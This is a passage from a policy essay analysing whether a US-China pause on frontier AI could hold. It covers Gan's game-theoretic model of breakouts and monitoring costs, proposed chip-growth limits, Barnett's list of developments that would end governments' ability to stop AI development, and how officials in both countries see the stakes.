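The assumption that a temporary lead is decisive matters just as much. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day, while the leader waits the full 36 months, overtakes the leader's frozen model. But the leader then restarts with all the compute it has accumulated and is still first to reach AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the breakout fails even though nobody responded to it. It succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

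Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier. The game assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, while Gan's simulation of a full race gives 80%. A government that believed the higher figure would rather let a cheater go ahead than join a race likely to kill everyone, so its threat to resume development would not be credible, and no monitoring could deter a breakout. After about six months of joint safety research, a race would become survivable enough to make the threat credible, but both countries would gain from the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the simulation, where unrestrained development by one country carries a 25% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth so little that support for the agreement ends almost at once.

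Rival states may not choose mutual restraint even when it is possible. If each expects the other to race, racing is its best response, however good the monitoring is. Gan shows that an agreement can hold but does not show that states will reach one. To do so, they would also need a reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a public halt at named sites that inspectors from both sides could visit.

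In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent any agreement. The example leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in. If a government feared losing its secrets about as much as it minded paying for the inspections, that risk would have the same effect as doubling the cost, and would prevent an agreement from the start.

The game also assumes that every finding is true and public, although real inspectors will raise false alarms and intelligence agencies will withhold some evidence. However, Gan considers only one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating, so the agreement could last longer.

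### Limiting chip growth as well

Since growing compute shrinks the window, an agreement could also limit that growth. If neither country added compute after the pause began, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months for as long as the freeze held, according to Gan's equations. Slowing growth would also help. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the window would take about 42 months to fall to the critical 6.89, longer than the planned pause.

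A limit on computing power would also make the end of an agreement less dangerous. The AI Futures Project compares computing power that builds up during a pause to "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, developers could turn all of it to capability research at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the pause. The group's Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop either side from using the stockpile this way, but keeping the stockpile smaller would be less drastic.

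A freeze on computing power would also restrict the customer services that make a pause tolerable. It would not affect chips that a state had already hidden, and better algorithms could still shorten the window. Gan's model assumes that a follower's research speeds up only through more compute or a more capable AI model, but real researchers also find useful improvements in small experiments.

A freeze would also hurt China more, because it would lock in America's advantage in chips. That is good for the response window, but it gives Beijing a good reason to refuse. The obvious concession is to let China's computing power grow until it matches America's, but that would make them near-equal rivals, whose agreements hold for the shortest time. Any chip limit Beijing could accept would probably need much cheaper monitoring.

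### How governments could lose the option

The window in Gan's model starts to shrink when a pause begins. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), published in August by Barnett of MIRI, examines what governments might lose before they agree to anything. It asks whether they could still stop AI development later if they came to believe they had to, and doesn't argue that they should stop it now.

Barnett describes 15 developments that would undermine an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty and sorts them into four groups:

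- Governments lose track of the hardware, because chips spread to too many owners or too many countries learn to make them.
- Limits on training stop working, because better algorithms or training spread across small sites let developers build dangerous models below the limit.
- Someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible, because economies depend on ever better AI, companies grow too powerful or rivals refuse inspections.

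Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones are mostly political. A government can change its mind about inspections or resist a company's lobbyists, but no one can withdraw an efficient algorithm once researchers know it. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of between three and 60, depending on the estimate. At the highest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 200 a year from now.

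Enforcement would change most if someone built a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a single cluster of a few. Governments would then have to worry about every cluster big enough to run the dangerous model. Ordering the developer to delete it wouldn't solve this, because the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains.

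Barnett defines dangerous models broadly, to include those that could directly cause a catastrophe, those that could substantially help to build such a model, and those that someone could modify to do either. Developers already rely heavily on AI for their research, so a strict reader could argue that dangerous models exist now under this definition. Barnett treats them as still to come, but accepts that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance or measure how much spread of hardware is too much. That uncertainty is Barnett's main reason for acting early. It also makes the argument hard to test, since someone could tell governments in any year that the window is closing.

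The recommended steps are a fairly small burden compared with a pause. Governments would find out where chips are, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, pay for research on monitoring and require developers to report what their models can do. They could also encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. None of this restrains development yet, and most of it would make monitoring cheaper, one of the most useful changes in Gan's model. A government that expects never to want a pause might still object to officials knowing so much about the industry and having so much influence over it.

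### How Washington and Beijing see the stakes

Gan's result depends heavily on how much governments value control, so what they say about winning matters. American officials often talk as if the winner will take everything. *MAD problem*, an article on the prospects for cooperation, quotes Bessent telling the Wall Street Journal in April that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over". Anthropic argues more carefully that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone, so democracies should build it first. The company would profit from a policy of keeping American developers ahead, but its chief executive has also asked for limits that would apply to Anthropic.

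Others doubt that a lead is worth so much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would be leading in, by how much and for how long. Having a slightly better model doesn't obviously outweigh a rival's advantage in factories, energy and engineers. If AI did become powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control it. If that is right, Gan's game sets the payoff for leading too high, and both countries have less reason to cheat than they think.

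China and the United States may have different goals for AI. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a Chinese strategy that prioritizes applications, quickly putting AI into factories, consumer products, surveillance and the armed forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* contrasts this with the approach of the American government, which it says is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and treats international governance as an obstacle. It reports that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they learn about AI could serve China's interests.

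If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, a secret Chinese breakout is less likely, so the race objection is much weaker and the United States could slow down at less risk. But China's emphasis on applications is weaker evidence of its aims than it looks, because a country short of advanced chips would probably emphasise applications whatever its long-term aims, and it could change course once it had more chips. The intelligence chief Chen Yixin's remark that better algorithms will bring the initiative on the battlefield doesn't suggest indifference to being ahead.

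If China has different aims, it might also see little need for an agreement. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagines the United States asking China to slow down, and Xi telling Trump to deal with his own AI if he is worried about it. The worst publicly known accidents of 2026 did happen at American companies. In Gan's terms, Beijing might think much of the danger comes from American development, and so expect the United States to bear most of the burden of restraint.

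Distrust makes this harder. *MAD problem* reports that some people in China suspect American laboratories of using safety to control the technology, or of asking for safety data to steal secrets. It cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically superior party. They remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century and fear a deal that would lock China into second place.

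In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the think tank IFP nevertheless recommends extending America's lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in talks. Gan's model supports the claim about time, since halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas adds almost three months to its catch-up time. The gain in leverage is more doubtful, both because of Zhao's point and because a follower that expects to do badly in a race has less to gain from an agreement. If the leader could expect 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would find cheating more tempting and would spend less on monitoring, and the example agreement would last 2.9 months.

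Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems ready to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps even hostile to it. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, also expected little agreement, and the leaders did not agree to a slowdown.

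Some of the people who build AI are more willing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after their accidents that month, but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both companies have since supported a coordinated slowdown, but neither has held back for long by itself, which fits the dilemma quite well.

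The same may be true of the two governments. They have occasionally agreed on restraint when both saw the danger. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* cites the agreement between Biden and Xi in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. They gave up little by agreeing, because neither wanted to leave that decision to a machine, but they would give up much more by limiting frontier AI.

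The two countries might still gain from an agreement even though they refuse to slow down, because countries with Gan's payoffs would also race if each expected the other to. To find out whether they would gain, one of them would have to offer to slow down if the other did too and let inspectors check. Neither has publicly made that offer.
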